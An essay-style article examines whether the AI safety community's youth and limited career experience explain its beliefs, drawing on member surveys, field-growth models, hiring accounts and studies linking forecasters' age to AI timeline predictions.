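# Youth and limited career experience in the AI safety community, and their effect on its views about AI

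## What the claim about youth says, and what would show it to be true

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, policy workers, funders and forum members whose main concern is severe or catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. According to the community's own surveys, most members are in their twenties and thirties, and many are early in their careers. Critics think this helps explain what the community believes, and some members partly agree.

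The claim comes in three forms. The first is that youth shortens people's timelines, meaning their forecasts of when AI will reach some stated level, usually given as the year by which they think it 50% likely. The second is that youth makes people more alarmed, because young people are quicker to feel that the world is ending. The third, which is more about inexperience than age, is that people who have never worked in government or run anything large will make naive plans for influencing those who do.

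The AI safety community has no formal membership. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces its origins to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute 25 years ago, and says its members now work on safety teams at AI companies and at non-profits such as Redwood Research and METR. Much of the money comes from donors with ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or time. Many researchers post their findings on LessWrong, the online forum of the rationalist community, before or instead of sending them to a journal. Applications to MATS, one of the training programmes for early-career researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. A field growing that fast will always be full of newcomers, whatever their ages.

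### Who makes the claim

A July 2023 article in the Anchorage Daily News is a good example of how outsiders make the claim. It described AI safety clubs on about 20 campuses, many with student leaders on fellowships of up to $80,000 a year from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and it listed "leadership roles for inexperienced graduates" among the things that hold the community together. It focused on a 23-year-old organiser at Stanford. Its main sceptic was Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who had worked on nuclear war and climate change for decades. The reporter called him too rooted in real science and politics for the forums' "dorm-room musings". Edwards himself complained that writers on the forums bypass expert vetting, a criticism that would apply equally to older writers.

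Insiders' complaints about youth are mostly about strategy. The LessWrong post *Good ideas aren't enough in AI policy* describes its author's former belief that an hour with a state senator would be enough to convince the senator that existential risk matters. The author now calls this way of thinking "a pitfall for many early-career governance people", since briefs and academic articles do not get a bill through Congress. In *Where Are the Older People in Our Movement?*, Bar (2025) made the broader complaint that EA, from which AI safety has drawn many of its people, is so young that it forgoes the influence and experience that come with age. Patrick Gruban, who discovered EA at 40 and was 50 when he replied to Bar, added that experienced recruits sometimes find their expertise unvalued in organisations whose leaders have little leadership experience.

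The alarm form has gentler advocates. Boaz Barak, a professor of computer science at Harvard who also works on OpenAI's alignment team, posted *You will be OK* on LessWrong around New Year 2026. It opens by saying that another post and its comments had made him "a bit concerned for young people around this community". When a reader took him to be describing unwise children who over-react, he denied it. He was worried about the effect of the belief on young people, and did not say that youth had produced it. The EA Forum post *Maybe AI risk shouldn’t affect your life plan all that much* goes further. It starts with young people who cite climate change when asked about having children, attributes this to an "apocalyptic mood", and describes something similar in worry about AI.

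The version of the claim about timelines is the hardest to attribute to a named person. The closest example is about an earlier generation. A 2016 Open Philanthropy review of past AI forecasts quoted a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, which described the "young" AI scientists of the 1950s and 60s as "explicit in their faith". Some researchers of that period thought that human-level machines might take only a couple of decades. People make the claim about today's community more as a suspicion than as a published argument. It is still worth testing, because surveys can record both people's numerical timelines and their ages.

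### Four things that "young" can mean

The word "young" in these complaints can refer to at least four properties. The first is age. The second is birth cohort, the generation a person belongs to, which doesn't change as they get older. Someone who trained during a slump in AI research will still have done so when they are 80. The third is career experience, meaning years of paid professional work of any kind. The fourth is field tenure, meaning years spent in AI safety, whatever came before. Three imaginary members of the community show how a person can be young in one of these senses and not in another.

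| Person | Age | Born about | Career experience | Field tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher who joined as a student | 24 | 2002 | 2 years | 5 years |
| Diplomat who joined last year | 55 | 1971 | 30 years | 1 year |
| Machine learning professor new to the subject | 40 | 1986 | 15 years | none |

A critic who says only that the community is "inexperienced" has not said which people should be listened to less, or about what. If the problem is that people over-rate arguments they have only just met, it applies to the diplomat and the professor more than to the 24-year-old, who has known the arguments for longer. If the problem is never having held a job where plans fail in public, it applies to the 24-year-old, and the diplomat's experience would help correct it. Thirty years of diplomacy are an excellent reason to consult the diplomat before approaching a foreign ministry, but not much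 of a reason to ask her when machines will be able to do scientific research. Roughly the reverse is true of the professor.

### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the claim is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Members of the AI safety community are young or inexperienced.
2. Their youth or inexperience changes what they believe about AI.
3. The change does not come from better evidence or better reasoning.
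4. So other people should give their views less weight.

Premise 1 can be checked by counting, though impressions can mislead. Bar guessed that the average age at a large EA conference in February 2025 was in the mid-20s, and one commenter replied that people who filled in the feedback survey averaged 30.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. If young people expected powerful AI sooner because they use the newest systems every day, while older people judge from memories of earlier ones, premises 1 and 2 would both be true, but the sensible response would be to move towards the young people's view. David Reinstein, aged 48, suggested something close to this in reply to Bar. He said the relevant expertise tends to be "new stuff" that older people have not learned, and gave AI safety as the biggest example.

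A real case shows how hard the premise can be to judge. In Krueger's *Diary of a Doomer*, David Krueger, now an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls late 2012, when he was giving up on a career in music and could not decide what to study. He watched Geoffrey Hinton's online course on neural networks, learned that Hinton's team had just won the leading image-recognition contest by an unprecedented margin, and saw a network produce text one character at a time. In an afternoon his estimate for human-level AI went from at least a century to a couple of decades. One could call that impressionable. But a technical result moved him, and deep learning did go on to take over the field. To use the episode in support of premise 3, a critic would have to show that a seasoned researcher watching the same lectures ought to have moved less. (It is also one man's memory, and people whose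 early enthusiasms came to nothing write fewer memoirs about them.)

Without premise 3, the argument is just "she is 24, so her forecast is wrong". This is the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by where the belief came from instead of by the reasons for it. But the origin of a belief is sometimes relevant. Someone who learns that a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees should stop relying on it, even though the room may well be at 20 degrees. According to premise 3, the community is partly like the stuck thermometer, and would have reached much the same views whatever the facts were. If that is right, it is fair to give less weight to members' say-so, but not to arguments that an outsider can check for herself. Nor would it be evidence for the opposite view, just as learning that the thermometer is stuck doesn't show that the room is cold.

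AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* shows what a proper case for premise 3 looks like. People who are already optimistic about progress in AI are more likely to go into the field, so experts' forecasts will tend to be early for reasons unrelated to their expertise. AI Impacts estimated the size of this bias at decades. The mechanism selects people by temperament, as premise 3 requires, but it has no connection with age. A professor of 60 who chose the field out of optimism at 25 went through the same filter as this year's graduates, so anyone who wants to discount the graduates' views in particular needs a further mechanism.

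Ben Landau-Taylor takes a similar route in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). He places fear of AI in a series of predicted technological dooms going back to the First World War, and argues that the public's appetite for such stories far exceeds the supply of good arguments for them. He thinks some intellectuals come to feel that the end is near partly because of ideology and psychological pressure. This is a version of premise 3, but he adds that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should evaluate apart from the pattern. He doesn't discuss the believers' ages, and one of his examples is awkward for anyone who would explain such fears by youth. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister aged 65, warned Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation from the air, and told the younger men that the responsibility would be theirs.

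### The same argument against older sceptics

The four steps follow just as smoothly if "young" is replaced with "established". Krueger (2023), in *Facing ai extinction*, came close to making that argument. After ten years in the field, he had concluded that AI researchers dismissed the risk of extinction for reasons that were mainly "cultural and historical". In his account, several waves of hype had failed, so researchers stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded, and then dismissed the outsiders who did ask. This version depends on premise 3 as much as the original does. We can't tell from the researchers' experience of failed booms alone whether they learned something true about AI forecasts or acquired a reflex.

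Krueger's diary gives the example of Yoshua Bengio, a founder of deep learning who was one of Krueger's supervisors in the mid-2010s, when Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the subject into the news. Bengio said then that people were concerned because they read too much science fiction, and pointed out that whales have bigger brains than humans without being superintelligent. He later became an ardent advocate for addressing the risk. Because he was older and more eminent by then, his change of mind fits badly with the idea that alarm is characteristic of young people, and with the idea that established scientists cannot change their minds.

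A smaller example comes from the Stanford course that Edwards taught with Steve Luby, a professor of medicine. Asked in 2023 whether AI could take over the computers it would need to end humanity, Edwards answered "Not happening", and expected people to stay in the loop for another 20 or 30 years. Luby seemed to find the arguments for worry persuasive. Both were senior academics, so we can't use seniority to decide which of them is right. Barak conceded the general point in passing when he told his readers that the heuristic of not trusting a middle-aged professor "has never been more relevant".

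The two discounts do not necessarily cancel. Each side has to produce its own evidence for premise 3, and there might be good evidence in one direction and none in the other.

### What a single survey can measure

Asking people their age and their timeline and comparing the answers would not settle Premise 2, because the comparison mixes three kinds of influence. An age effect comes from how old people are, a cohort effect from when they were born or trained, and a period effect from the year in which they are asked. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022, for instance, could have had a period effect by shortening everybody's timeline at once.

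Age is simply the year of the survey minus the year of birth. Write *A* for age, *C* for birth year and *P* for survey year, so that *C* = *P* − *A*, and suppose that the number of years a person expects to wait for powerful AI is

*aA* + *cC* + *pP*,

where *a*, *c* and *p* are the sizes of the age, cohort and period effects. In a single survey everyone answers in the same year. Substituting for *C* gives

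(*a* − *c*)*A* + (*c* + *p*)*P*,

and the second term is the same for every respondent. The survey therefore measures *a* − *c* and nothing else. Say that 25-year-olds expect to wait 5 years and 55-year-olds 20, a gap of half a year per year of age. Perhaps people grow more cautious as they get older (*a* = 0.5, *c* = 0), in which case today's 25-year-olds will come round. Or perhaps each generation is more impatient than the last and stays so for life (*a* = 0, *c* = −0.5), in which case they never will. The figures are identical.

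Repeating the survey only partly solves the problem. Following the same people over time measures *a* + *p*, since they age as the calendar advances. Comparing the 25-year-olds of one year with those of another measures *c* + *p*. The difference between the two is *a* − *c*, which the original survey already measured. However many years the surveys cover, they give only two independent equations for three unknowns, so the researcher has to add an outside assumption, for example that one of the effects is zero. This limit applies only to steady trends, and repeated surveys would still show a sudden jump in everyone's answers just after a major release.

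Selection also complicates the evidence, because a survey of the community reaches only people who joined and stayed. If members who grow less worried leave for other work, long-serving members will look more alarmed than newcomers even though nobody has become more alarmed. Reinstein's reply to Bar separates generational effects of this kind from those of age. University groups have been recruiting for only about a decade, which favours recent generations. Age matters because parents find a pay cut harder to accept and older professionals may dislike taking direction from "a bunch of kids". These effects all change who is in the community, but none implies that people change their minds about AI as they get older.

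Forecasts whose dates have passed avoid some of this problem. If 25-year-olds had predicted the AI of 2026 less accurately than 55-year-olds who had the same information on the same date, an outsider would have reason to discount the younger group's next predictions, whether the cause was their age or their generation. Outsiders can also see whether plans to influence governments succeed, though many other things affect the result. Fear of extinction is harder to check, because nobody would be alive to confirm it if it came true.

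## How young and how inexperienced the community is, and why

Nobody has counted the AI safety community, so the evidence comes from two surveys, one of EA and one of LessWrong, and some figures from the programmes that train newcomers for jobs in the field. This is fairly good evidence that the community is young. The claim that it is inexperienced has to be assessed separately for industry, government and management experience, which are scarce to very different degrees.

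### What the surveys found

Effective altruists run the larger survey, which 2,078 people answered in 2024. The respondents' median age was 31 and their mean age 32.4, up from 25 and 27.4 in 2014. The median would have risen by ten years if the same people had answered both times. It rose by six, presumably because younger people joined and others dropped out.

The median respondent in 2024 had first got involved at 24. The mean age was 26.7 overall, but rose from about 25 among people who joined in the early years to about 28 among recent joiners. In 2024, 56.7% of respondents worked full-time and 23.3% were students (some were both). The share of students had fallen since 2022. Part of the change may be due to differences in who replied, because about 40% fewer people took the survey in 2024 than in 2022. The organisers also suspect that people with only a loose attachment to EA tend not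 to take part, but they can't check this because nobody knows the makeup of the whole movement.

An unofficial census of LessWrong, also from 2024, had 279 respondents. Their median age was 31, with a quarter aged 25 or younger and a quarter aged 37 or older. The median was 28 in *2022 Survey Results*, which covered 186 people, and 29 in the following year's census. Ageing alone can't raise the median by three years in two, so the mix of respondents must have changed as well. The organiser kept the next round, the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), open into January 2026 and planned an analysis for later that month, but the 2024 results seem to be the latest published.

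Both surveys only roughly represent people who work on AI safety. EA also includes people whose main concern is malaria or factory farming, and the organiser of the LessWrong census admits to ignoring most of the site's posts about AI. Of the 267 LessWrong respondents who named a field, 41 (15.4%) worked or studied in AI, and some of them may build AI products and have no interest in safety.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from January 2026, Ryan Kidd, who helps run the MATS training programme for AI safety researchers, put the median fellow's age at 27. The youngest are 18, and the oldest in a recent cohort was between 55 and 60. About 20% have no bachelor's degree and about 15% already have a doctorate. Earlier fellows look slightly better qualified. MATS (2024) surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72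 (46%) replied. The highest degree was a PhD for 20% of them, a master's for 40% and a bachelor's for 40%. But some had had two years since the programme to finish a degree, and alumni who had left the field had less reason to reply. Of the respondents, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, or in the closely related work of controlling systems that might not. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently.

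*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on a survey of about 125 alignment researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. One reader nevertheless expected the respondents to be more junior than the term "alignment researcher" suggests, with many lacking full-time jobs in the field.

MATS takes people near the start of their careers in AI safety, so its median age of 27 is probably too low for the community as a whole. A typical age of around 30, with a long tail of older people, would fit all of these figures.

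### Young compared with whom

Around 30 is young for a workforce, since the median American worker is about 42, but it is not especially young for the kinds of work the community does. The AI researchers Vael Gates interviewed about risk had a median age of about 30, and Americans who earn doctorates typically finish them at about 31. In most years, more than half of the programmers who answer Stack Overflow's annual developer survey are under 35, although they too are self-selected. Congressional staff also tend to be young, particularly the legislative assistants who handle subjects such as technology, so a 29-year-old from an AI policy group who visits a congressional office will often meet someone her own age.

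Legislative assistants, however, work for politicians whose average age is close to 60, and doctoral students have supervisors. Two organisations can have the same median age even if one has several people over 50 in charge and the other has none. AI safety has few older people in senior roles. One participant in a 2026 round of interviews with senior staff said that colleagues in AI safety were, on average, much younger than those in any other sector the participant had worked in.

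### Industry careers and government careers

Surveys suggest that many people in the pool from which AI safety recruits have worked at companies, although critics sometimes suggest that members of the community have never held an ordinary job. In the LessWrong census, 40% of respondents did for-profit work, a further 9.8% were self-employed, and only 18.9% were students. The most common field was practical computing, at 36.7%. Among effective altruists, 15% said that their main career strategy was earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate from the salary. Those donors aren't AI safety workers, but they are part of the pool from which the field recruits.

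Surveys of the community may miss some of the most experienced people involved. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described two kinds of safety job at the leading AI companies. Researchers try out new ideas, and a separate group of engineers builds the successful ones into products without making the models worse at other things. The engineering job requires skills that usually take years in industry to develop, and the companies mostly fill it from their existing engineering staff, some of whom may never have read LessWrong.

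The complaint about government experience is better supported. Only nine of the 275 LessWrong respondents who gave their occupation worked in government. In the United States, where about half of the respondents live, roughly one in seven workers is employed by government, although most of those are teachers, police officers and the like. Hiring managers also told MATS that many technically strong candidates for governance jobs did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how policy is really made, and that people learn much of this only by working in government. MATS held fewer interviews about governance than about technical work, so this finding comes from a handful of people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, mentions unpublished data that also suggest a need for experienced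 political operators. Its author was less certain about policy than about any other kind of work the review covers.

How young and inexperienced the community looks also depends on whom one counts. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates the number of full-time equivalents at each of the organisations it lists. It puts about 500 people in non-technical work, of whom 85, or about one in six, work at three government bodies: the European AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some of these officials may have come to AI through a normal civil service career and not see themselves as part of the same community as LessWrong users. The criticism that the community is young and inexperienced fits people who came up through EA, LessWrong and the fellowships better than it fits everyone who works on AI safety for a living.

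### Why most members are new

A little algebra shows how many newcomers fast growth brings. Suppose that the headcount *N* grows at a steady rate *g* and that people leave at a steady rate *d*, whatever their length of service. The field has to replace its leavers and grow as well, so it takes on (*g* + *d*)*N* people a year. If we go back *s* years, the field was smaller by a factor of exp(−*gs*), and it took on correspondingly fewer people. Of those, a fraction exp(−*ds*) are still there today. The people who joined *s* years ago therefore make up a share of today's workforce equal to

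(*g* + *d*) exp(−(*g* + *d*)*s*)

per year of joining. Adding up these shares from today back to *t* years ago gives the proportion with less than *t* years of field tenure:

1 − exp(−(*g* + *d*)*t*).

Growth and turnover affect the share of newcomers in the same way. A field that stays the same size but replaces a third of its people every year has as large a share of newcomers as one that grows quickly and loses nobody.

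Estimates of *g* range from 21% to 40%. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* fits a curve to technical staff numbers from 2010 to 2025 and estimates growth of 21% a year, with about 30% for non-technical staff. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a November 2025 post, says the number of researchers in the field is growing by 25% a year. A cruder comparison, between the estimates of 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, implies 40% a year. The table assumes that 8% of people leave each year (*d* = 0.08), which is a guess because nobody seems to have measured the rate.

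| Annual growth | *g* | Share with under 5 years in the field | Median field tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33% | 8.7 years |
| 21% (technical staff) | 0.191 | 74% | 2.6 years |
| 25% (researchers at work) | 0.223 | 78% | 2.3 years |
| 30% (non-technical staff) | 0.262 | 82% | 2.0 years |
| 40% (400 people to 1,100) | 0.337 | 88% | 1.7 years |

With 21% growth, the share with under five years' experience would be 61% if nobody ever left and 86% if the leaving rate were 0.2, so it is a majority either way. The growth figure is less secure because the analysis credits every organisation with its present staff from the day of its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, appears to have had 30 safety researchers in 2010. A reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research anywhere, and the analyst agreed that the model's figure of about 50 was too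 high. Overcounting the past makes growth look slower than it was, so 74% is more likely to be too low than too high. Another reader noticed that each revision of the data had added people the previous version missed, and suggested that the true number today might be 50% higher than the estimate or even double it. This would not affect the table if the analyst had missed the same proportion every year.

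The cruder 40% figure, by contrast, overstates growth, because the 2025 search was more thorough and included organisations that the 2022 count left out.

The formula only estimates how long people have been in the field, so it would give the same 74% if every recruit were 50. If people typically join at about 27, as MATS fellows do, and the typical member joined two or three years ago, the typical member is about 30, which is roughly what the surveys suggest.

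Recruitment has sped up since those estimates. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, between 2,000 and 2,500 people should complete technical research fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as the field employed a year earlier. Many will not find jobs in the field, but if one in four did, it would grow by about half in a year.

### Recruiting on campus

Funders deliberately sought young people. According to the Anchorage Daily News, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) began to prioritise AI risk in 2016, when working on it brought little money or status. It set out to build a pipeline of young people who would join leading companies and push for change from within. Besides the student fellowships, it offered campus groups up to $100,000 a year for expenses. It also funded older academics, giving Edwards and Luby more than $1.5 million to start a research initiative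 on existential risk at Stanford.

Gabriel Mukobi, the 23-year-old in the newspaper's article, openly stated a preference for students when he announced the Stanford AI Alignment group in 2022. His announcement included a drawing of a tree in which the soil was a broad group of students, the roots were the most promising of them, and the trunk was a pipeline into careers. He was worried about the reputational risks of working in a field that some people consider sketchy, and wrote that "we'll prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". He presumably meant professors who did not share the group's concerns.

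The plan is evidence of what one organiser intended. In June 2023, Mukobi added a note to *The Tree of Life* saying that the group had diverged significantly from some of what he first laid out, but he did not list the changes. By then, about 100 students had completed the group's discussion courses, and Stanford's computer science department was about to offer its own alignment class, taught by a postdoctoral fellow.

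Still, a group that followed the original plan would create a selection effect by bringing in students who found the arguments convincing and avoiding professors who did not.

Students are also cheap to reach. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that university groups reach large numbers of people and give their organisers experience and credibility long before a first job. Kairos, the organisation that supports them, managed this with three employees until the spring of 2026. Several organisations advise mid-career professionals who want to switch, but the review found nothing comparable in scale, and its author was unsure whether anything for older people could work as well, since young people are easier to find. (The author is a case of low field tenure, having been around AI safety for four months when the review came out, and says so.)

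After university, the usual way into technical work is a fellowship, and many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. They are open to older people, as the 55-year-olds at MATS show, but Reinstein's point about parents and pay cuts also applies to living on a stipend for a few months.

### The shortage of senior people

The people MATS interviewed said a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise newcomers was a major bottleneck, even for organisations that had the money to hire. Each supervisor can take on only a few juniors before the supervision gets worse, so employers choose people who need very little of it, mostly those who already have experience. Employers trust a recommendation from a colleague they know far more than an academic reference ("every professor says their students are brilliant"). They also find three months, the usual length of a fellowship project, too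 short to tell whether someone can do research independently or does well only under close guidance.

A shortage of people to manage new hires explains how organisations can complain that they lack talent while hundreds of people complain that nobody will hire them. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the alignment science team at Anthropic was tripling in size each year and that FAR AI, a research non-profit, was doubling. One person at Anthropic had 18 direct reports. In teams that flat, he said, hiring depends mainly on whether a candidate is good enough to justify the extra management. The shortage tends to perpetuate itself, because juniors whom nobody has time to train don't become seniors who could train others.

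The supply of would-be mentors is at least growing. *AI safety undervalues founders* reports that applications to mentor at MATS rise 2.2-fold each year and applications to be a fellow 1.8-fold, while the number of researchers at work rises only 1.25-fold. It attributes the gap to a culture that gives researchers more status than people who build organisations, and to funders who held back young organisations' growth, sometimes deliberately. An influential memo in 2022 had argued against building a mass movement because it would dilute the field's quality. The post comes from someone who runs one of these organisations and admits to a conflict of interest and to offering "a lot of hot takes". If its account is right, the field could have grown faster, and an even larger share of its members would now be newcomers.

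People in the field disagree about whether experience is becoming more or less useful. Kidd thinks young people have an advantage with the latest AI tools, because they have used them constantly and the tools are too new for anyone to have decades of practice. He also says that fellows who arrive with research experience do much better at MATS on average. The hiring managers said that senior engineers get far more out of AI tools because they can tell when code is badly designed, whereas juniors often accept what the tool produces and leave somebody else to rewrite it. These accounts could both be true, because knowing how to use a tool is different from knowing when its output is bad. The employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical tasks within two to five years. If they act on that, hiring will push the average age up.

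Outside research, the pattern is clearest among grant-makers, who decide which projects survive. Only 30 to 60 people worldwide work as grant-makers in AI safety, and they hand out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation close to EA, treats grant-making as a job for people who are already experts in a field, but according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, foundations often fill these posts with quite junior people. Julian Hazell, for example, says Open Philanthropy gave him his first full-time job in AI safety after graduate school.

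When the reviewer asked a grant-maker in AI governance why the community is so young and inexperienced, the grant-maker answered that senior people in AI safety usually have something more valuable to do, and that experienced people from outside the community have not always worked out. The grant-maker also said that the most important qualities, such as caring about the same goals and taking the initiative, don't depend on experience, so it is usually better to hire someone young and give them time to learn. The grant-maker argued that even a background in political advocacy teaches less than one would think, because advocates rarely find out which of their actions made a difference and disagree strongly with each other about it. This last argument is reasonable, but it covers only one of the things that experience teaches. A former advocate may not know which campaign changed a vote but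 still know how to read a budget, or when a legislature breaks for the summer. As the review notes, the grant-maker had also started in the job early in their own career, and so was not a neutral judge.

### How experienced applicants fared

Some experienced professionals struggle to move into AI safety, even though the field is short of senior people. In 2026 a small team of interviewers who were themselves trying to enter the field spoke to 18 experienced professionals trying to do the same, and to seven people who led organisations in the field or matched candidates to jobs there. The professionals had worked for 15 years on average, in technology, law, government, healthcare and other fields. At least three had given up stable, well-paid jobs to make the change. One went through eight stages over eight months for a post managing a small team, including two tests that took eight hours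 in total. Some had interviewers who were early in their careers or who relied heavily on AI-generated questions. Seven of the 18 reached a point where carrying on no longer seemed sustainable. Five had started building something of their own.

Their most common difficulty was showing that they belonged. People on the hiring side described questions about which events candidates had attended, which programmes they had completed and how fluently they used the community's vocabulary. A 23-year-old who is already in the community does better on such questions than a former hospital administrator. One reader of the results, who had worked in public health for more than 20 years, mostly in government, wrote that several people had told her former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. She replied that public health workers constantly have to make decisions about new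 problems without enough information.

These accounts come mostly from people who got in touch after an earlier article about problems with hiring, so people with a grievance are probably overrepresented. The interviewers also didn't separate people who had eventually found a job from those still looking. The interviews can't show whether experience counts against an applicant, because they don't compare experienced applicants with young ones, nearly all of whom are also rejected when a programme accepts fewer than 3%. They do show that 15 years of work elsewhere doesn't make entry easy.

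Employers have reasons to be cautious about hiring. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and recruiters reported spending between 30 seconds and five minutes on each CV. Written applications have become a poor guide now that AI can tailor them to any job description. One recruiter met candidates who could not discuss the experience listed on their CVs. In work trials at one organisation, people with impressive backgrounds in operations did worse than expected, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. In a team of ten, one bad appointment can use up much of the year. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says the available candidates tend to be either "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors", where "aligned" means committed to the organisation's mission. A hiring manager may easily mistake a newcomer's unfamiliarity with the field for a lack of commitment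 to it.

How much that unfamiliarity matters depends on how quickly an outsider can catch up. Several managers in the team's first round of interviews thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most non-research jobs within weeks, while a junior would need many years to acquire the same judgement and contacts. One organisation had hired a senior person with no background in the field, who picked up the context within weeks and greatly improved how it worked. A former organiser of AI safety groups in Australia and New Zealand was sceptical. He thought people who believe they have understood the field's competing views in a few weeks are usually fooling themselves, as he once had, unless they have had a lot of individual mentoring. He said an accountant might never need to understand those views, but argued that for other roles the employer must either find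 someone who already shares the mission and can follow the strategy, or severely limit how far the new hire can rise.

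## Whether youth leads to short timelines

A community whose typical member is around 30 might have short timelines because of its age, despite it, or for unrelated reasons. People who suspect that age is responsible usually offer one of three explanations. The first is that young people do not remember the earlier AI booms that came to nothing. The second is that they use the newest systems more than older people do and are more impressed by them. The third is that they share a general human tendency to expect great events within their own lifetimes.

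If any of these is right, forecasts should vary with age or experience in a particular way. Enough people have predicted when human-level AI will arrive that researchers have checked for this. Most of the data come from AI researchers and public commentators rather than the AI safety community, but a tendency common to young people should also appear in those groups.

### The Maes-Garreau law

In 2007 Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine proposed a name for the idea about lifetimes, the Maes-Garreau law, after Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, and the writer Joel Garreau. The law holds that most favourable predictions about a future technology fall close to the latest date at which they could come true within the predictor's lifetime. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces it to Maes, who looked for everyone who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers, and compared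 each predicted date with the year in which the predictor would turn 70. The years matched in every case, but nobody kept the data. Kelly then did a small search for predictions of a technological "singularity", and found only that many people expected it within their lifetime.

Applied to AI, the law makes young people's timelines longer. If someone of age *A* expects to live to age *L*, the wait for AI should be about

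*L* − *A* years.

The wish to see great events does not explain why young people have short timelines. If it led people to predict that AI would arrive near the end of their lives, the young would have longer timelines than the old. A 25-year-old who expected to reach 85 would put AI 60 years away, while a 60-year-old with the same life expectancy would put it 25 years away. If people merely wanted AI to arrive before they died, a 25-year-old could still wait longer than an older person. The young would also have longer timelines if, more cynically, forecasters chose dates just after they retired.

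*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested the law on 257 public statements about the future of AI, going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave some sort of date. Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the 50% year if the predictor gave one. The predictor's life expectancy could be estimated in 55 cases. If the law were true, the predicted dates should cluster around the predictors' expected deaths, but only 12 of the 55 (22%) fell within five years of them. An earlier analysis of the same statements, in the post *AI timeline predictions*, had found six out of 37 (16%).

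Even the 22% figure overstates the evidence for the law, because some forecasts would fit it by coincidence. About a third of the experts in the collection put AI between 16 and 25 years away, so a 58-year-old with 22 years left to live would fit the law just by making the most common kind of forecast.

AI Impacts tested this more directly by comparing people's ages with how long they expected to wait for AI, using a later version of the data. The correlation was −0.017. Older people expected AI sooner, as Kelly's law predicts, but age accounted for only about 0.03% of the variation. This is as much a problem for the critics as for Kelly, because the critics' argument requires older people to have clearly longer timelines.

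The collection is not a fair sample of opinion, because people who think AI is close have more reason to publish a date, and people who think it impossible have no date to publish. Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to an error in building and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. Her correction applied to the comparison between experts and non-experts, not to the finding about lifespans, but it has not spread as widely as the original claim. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeated both findings almost nine years after the correction.

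The supposed motive also fits people in AI safety poorly. AI Impacts points out that people who hope to escape death have an obvious reason to want mind-copying to arrive in time, but a much weaker reason to want human-level AI. Wishful thinking would lead someone who thinks AI may well kill everybody to predict a later date.

### Seniority and AI researchers' forecasts

Surveys of AI researchers don't depend on who chose to publish a date, although researchers can still decline to answer. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reports a 2016 survey sent to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, of whom 352 (21%) replied. The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast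 gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years.

The team compared each person's expected wait, on a logarithmic scale that gives differences as percentages, with gender, citations, region, question wording and seniority, measured in years since starting a PhD. Researchers one standard deviation more senior gave waits about 10% longer. That is the direction the critics would expect, but the margin of error runs from 15% shorter to 42% longer, and a difference at least this large would turn up by chance nearly half the time if seniority had no effect. The survey therefore can't rule out a moderate effect of seniority. It did find a large effect of geography. Researchers who had been undergraduates in North America expected to wait 74 years, compared with 30 years for those who had been undergraduates in Asia.

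Three years later, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked authors from the same two conferences a similar question, using years since the first degree as a proxy for age. This time older respondents gave slightly *shorter* timelines, though the estimate (−0.089) was hardly bigger than its standard error (0.077). Zhang and colleagues warned that none of their findings about who gives short timelines would remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of variables tested. Respondents who knew more about AI safety gave somewhat longer timelines, if anything, but that difference could also easily be chance.

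The 2022 AI Impacts survey asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI, but did not collect their ages. A plot of their years of experience against their forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) showed little or no correlation.

| Data | Measure of age or experience | Timelines of older or more experienced people |
|---|---|---|
| Public predictions | Age | Very slightly shorter (correlation −0.017) |
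| 2016 survey of researchers | Years since starting a PhD | About 10% longer per standard deviation, not significant |
| 2019 survey of researchers | Years since first degree | Slightly shorter, not significant |
| 2022 survey of researchers | Years in their area of AI | Very slightly longer, little or no correlation |

Four attempts to find an effect of youth on timelines all produced results close to zero, two linking youth to shorter timelines and two to longer ones. Youth therefore probably doesn't have a strong effect, but these attempts could have missed a weak one.

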